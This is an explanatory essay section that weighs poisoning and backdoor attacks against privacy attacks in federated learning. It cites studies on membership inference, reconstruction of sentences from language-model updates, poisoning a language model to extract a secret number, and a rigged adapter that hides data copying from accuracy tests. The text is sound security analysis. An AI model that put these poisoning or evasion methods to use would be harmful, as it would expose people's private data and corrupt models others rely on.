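Any client the server admits can attempt poisoning without breaking into anything. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully compromised server as a somewhat unrealistic threat, since servers usually run in controlled environments. Malicious clients are easier to introduce and harder to detect.

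A poisoned model can also harm people who took no part in training it. The server sends the model to every client, and the operator may release it to many more users. Chen and colleagues add that participants may lose confidence in a disrupted model and leave, which would deprive the federation of their data.

Meanwhile, few platforms offer a way to filter updates, and secure aggregation makes filtering harder.

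This case is somewhat weaker because poisoning is usually less effective under realistic conditions and some of the damage goes away on its own. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues note that when a single client replaces the model to stop it from converging, the distortion lasts only a few rounds, and possibly only one. That is less reassuring if the attack comes in the last round before release or plants a durable backdoor.

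### The case for privacy

Organizations usually choose federated learning to keep data private. The EDPS describes federated learning as particularly useful where sensitive data or legal requirements make it impractical to collect everything in one place. If an attacker can recover the data from the updates, the participants have accepted the extra cost and complexity of a federation without getting its main benefit.

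Participants also have legal duties whether or not anyone attacks them. Hogan Lovells' *AI and federated learning*, a law firm's guide for drug developers, explains that local training must comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Organisations that train together may share legal responsibility for the processing. Because the model updates they share may not count as anonymous, they may have to study possible leaks before training.

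An honest-but-curious server can attack without doing anything unusual, because it only has to store the updates it was supposed to receive and analyse them on its own computers. It can also keep them for years and try again when better attacks appear. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues point out that the server may know who its clients are, for example if a telecoms company runs it. The company could then connect a recovered record to a named customer.

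The main weakness in this argument is that attempts to recover training data often fail. Valadi and colleagues found it improbable that a server following the protocol could reconstruct images from modern, well-optimised vision models by matching gradients. But they leave open whether this applies to other kinds of data, and Shrikanth and colleagues recovered many sentences exactly from language-model updates.

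### How the two compare

Good evidence is lacking on how often attacks on either security or privacy happen. None of NIST's examples of real poisoning involves a federated system, and the results on inference attacks come from experiments. The lack of reports is especially weak evidence about privacy, because a successful attacker may leave nothing to report. Researchers have made similar corrections in both fields, and Valadi and colleagues compare their work on privacy to Shejwalkar and colleagues' study of poisoning under production conditions.

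The severity of an attack depends on what the model does and what the data contain. A backdoor could injure someone if the model reads medical scans, but probably not if it recommends films. A leaked HIV diagnosis can do far more harm than a leaked shopping preference. Accuracy figures and reconstruction scores do not measure these differences, so they cannot establish which kind of attack is worse.

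Poisoning changes the model, so the operator can test for it. Testing helps much more against attacks that ruin accuracy than against backdoors, since the operator may never try the input that triggers a backdoor. Passive inference leaves the model unchanged, so testing can't reveal it. A server that alters the model to extract more data is easier to catch than a passive one, because clients can inspect what they receive.

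An operator can replace a poisoned model by restoring an older one or training a new one, but nobody can make an attacker forget a patient's diagnosis. This is the clearest difference between the two risks, and it favours treating privacy as the larger concern. However, an operator can replace a poisoned model only after discovering the problem, and replacing a faulty medical model does not undo the treatment decisions that doctors made with it.

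Privacy defences are more widely available than security defences, but the formal guarantee of differential privacy can greatly reduce accuracy. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues argued in 2021 that strong differential privacy was incompatible with reasonable accuracy when clients add the noise themselves. If $\varepsilon$ is simply added up across rounds, a total of 1 over 100 rounds allows only 0.01 per round. Google has since released a keyboard model with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.994, but it had millions of phones and a trusted server to add the noise. Small federations lack mature filters for malicious updates, and they cannot hide an individual contribution as easily.

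Privacy is arguably the larger concern when the harms are of similar size, because a leak is harder to notice and impossible to reverse, but security should probably come first when people will rely on the model for decisions that could hurt them.

### Attacks that combine the two

An attacker can use corruption to cause leakage, although this comparison treats them as separate events. In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) showed that poisoning a model can make it reveal more about other people's training data.

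A simple classifier that labels an input by a majority vote among its nearest training examples illustrates the idea. Suppose it uses three neighbours, and an attacker wants to know whether a particular record is in the training data. The attacker adds two copies of the record, one with the right label and one with a wrong label, and a slightly different third example with the same wrong label.

| Is the record in the training data? | Three nearest examples | Model's answer |
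|---|---|---|
| Yes | The real record (right), one copy (right), one copy (wrong) | Right |
| No | One copy (right), one copy (wrong), the third example (wrong) | Wrong |

The real record breaks the tie, so the model's answer shows whether that record is present. Adding many correct copies would not work, because the model would then give the right answer whether or not the real record was present.

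Neural networks do not offer such a clean test, but poisoning still helped a great deal. On CIFAR-10 photographs, Tramèr and colleagues added just eight examples aimed at one target image. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the attack detected 59% of the images that really were in the training data, up from 7% without poisoning. To see what this means, suppose the attacker initially thinks there is a 1% chance that a record was used. After a positive result, the chance rises to

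$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.59}{0.01 \times 0.59 + 0.99 \times 0.001} \approx 86\%$$

Without poisoning, it would rise to only 41%. In another test, finding a secret six-digit number in a language model's training text typically took 9,018 guesses without poisoning and 230 with 64 poisoned sentences.

In these experiments, which were not federated, the attacker contributed data once and could only query the finished model. A malicious client in federated learning can see the model repeatedly and change its approach, so it has more opportunities to attack, although averaging over many clients would dilute its influence.

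Mo and colleagues tested a related attack in a federation. The table shows how often the attack correctly predicted whether a hospital record was in honest clients' non-IID training data. In the last column, the attacker could not see the honest clients' updates.

| Defence | Passive attack | Poisoning, all updates visible | Poisoning, only own updates visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (FedAvg) | 62% | 90% | 86% |
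| Median | 57% | 93% | 84% |
| Trimmed mean | 61% | 89% | 81% |
| Differential privacy | 63% | 91% | 87% |
| Angular trimmed mean | 60% | 85% | 77% |

The last defence, which the team designed, discards the updates whose directions differ most from the others. It helped only moderately. The figures somewhat overstate the attack's effectiveness because they come from its best round, which a real attacker might not be able to identify.

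Tramèr and colleagues note that differential privacy provably protects a person's data even in a poisoned dataset. That protection may be very weak when $\varepsilon$ is large, so the differential privacy result does not necessarily contradict their point.

Yue and colleagues found that standard defences against poisoning and leakage sometimes increased the leak when a client sent malicious updates to reconstruct other clients' images. A badly chosen defence improved the quality of the reconstructed images by 10–15%. One possible reason is that some filters discard honest updates, so fewer of them are mixed together in the result.

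A server can also combine the two kinds of attack. The rigged adapter that Shi and colleagues designed copies clients' text into separate neurons without making the model less accurate, so an operator or client who tested only accuracy would find nothing wrong. The adapter adds the same amount to every value in a layer, and the model's next step removes that amount by subtracting the average. For example, the values 1, 2 and 6 become −2, −1 and 3 after the subtraction, whether or not the adapter first adds 10 to each.

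Tramèr and colleagues connect such attacks to the old computer security principle that there is no privacy without integrity. The reverse also happens in GAN-based poisoning, where the attacker imitates other clients' data before corrupting the model. The distinction between security and privacy is still useful, since passive inference needs no corruption. It becomes misleading when an operator chooses defences for each separately, because a defence against one threat can leave the other untouched or make it worse.

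Blanco-Justicia and colleagues propose a way to protect both security and privacy. Clients would pass their updates among themselves before one of them submits each update to the server, so the server could inspect every update without knowing who produced it. However, this protects privacy only if the data do not identify anyone, which rules out names and photographs. It also makes it harder to exclude a client that repeatedly sends malicious updates.

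### A phone keyboard

For a keyboard like Gboard, privacy is the larger concern. People type messages, addresses and medical questions on their phones, and a server that kept individual updates could collect material from millions of users. The greatest danger is therefore at the server, so secure aggregation, trusted hardware and differential privacy are especially important.

Poisoning is harder on this scale, especially if the server limits the size of updates. It also tends to have milder consequences. A backdoor could make the keyboard suggest an insult or a political slogan to many people, but users can ignore a suggestion, and engineers can withdraw the model.

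Security would matter more if the same phones trained a filter for fraudulent messages. Criminals could profit from a backdoor that let their messages through, and users might not notice that the filter had failed. There is little direct evidence for either case. The closest large experiments used posts from Reddit and Stack Overflow, which people wrote for the public.

### A hospital consortium

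Privacy concerns can determine whether a hospital project goes ahead. The Swedish heart-failure pilot, which involved Sahlgrenska University Hospital and the healthcare provider Region Halland, used no real personal data, according to *Decentraliserad AI inom hälso- och sjukvården* (2023), a presentation by Sweden's data protection authority, IMY. Concern about a future leak still stopped the pilot from being extended.

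Small federations give patients less protection from other participants. Mo and colleagues found that their attack became less accurate when they increased the total number of clients from 8 to 30 and kept only one malicious. With three malicious clients out of ten, the attack was right almost every time unless the server used the researchers' own defence.

Once doctors start using the model, however, security becomes at least as important. A model that misses a disease in some patients could do more harm than many privacy breaches. Robust rules offer little protection when there are only four or five hospitals. Each hospital can test the model on its own patients before using it, which should reveal a general loss of accuracy but could miss a backdoor that affects a rare condition.

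*Technical and Legal Aspects of Federated Learning in Bioinformatics* (2025) recommends that consortia treat every party as untrusted and take internal threats as seriously as external ones. It also calls for encryption, identity checks and detailed access logs. The logs can help investigators find out which hospital sent a harmful update, but they cannot show what a hospital did with a model after downloading it.

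### Competing banks

Suppose two rival banks train a fraud detector together. Because there are only two clients, each bank can work out the other's update, even if a cryptographic protocol hides everything except the result. Each also has a commercial reason to study that update for clues about the other bank's customers or losses.

Poisoning could make membership inference easier. Tramèr and colleagues tested a case in which the attacker supplies half the training data, as one of two equal partners might. Poisoning reduced the error rate of membership inference across all the other party's records by a factor of eight. Secure multi-party computation would not prevent this, because the attacker can follow the protocol exactly while supplying harmful data. The experiments did not use bank records, so the effect on a real fraud detector could be larger or smaller.

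Differential privacy for individual records would help protect customers, and it may reduce accuracy only slightly if each bank has millions of customers. But it would not hide facts about a bank's customers as a group, such as the share who fall behind on loans, which may be what a competitor most wants to know.

A bank has less reason to corrupt a fraud detector that it plans to use, but fraudsters do have a reason. If they controlled one bank's client, they could try to plant a backdoor that makes their transfers look legitimate at both banks. The banks therefore need to protect their data from each other and their model from criminals. The same malicious training data could threaten both the data and the model.
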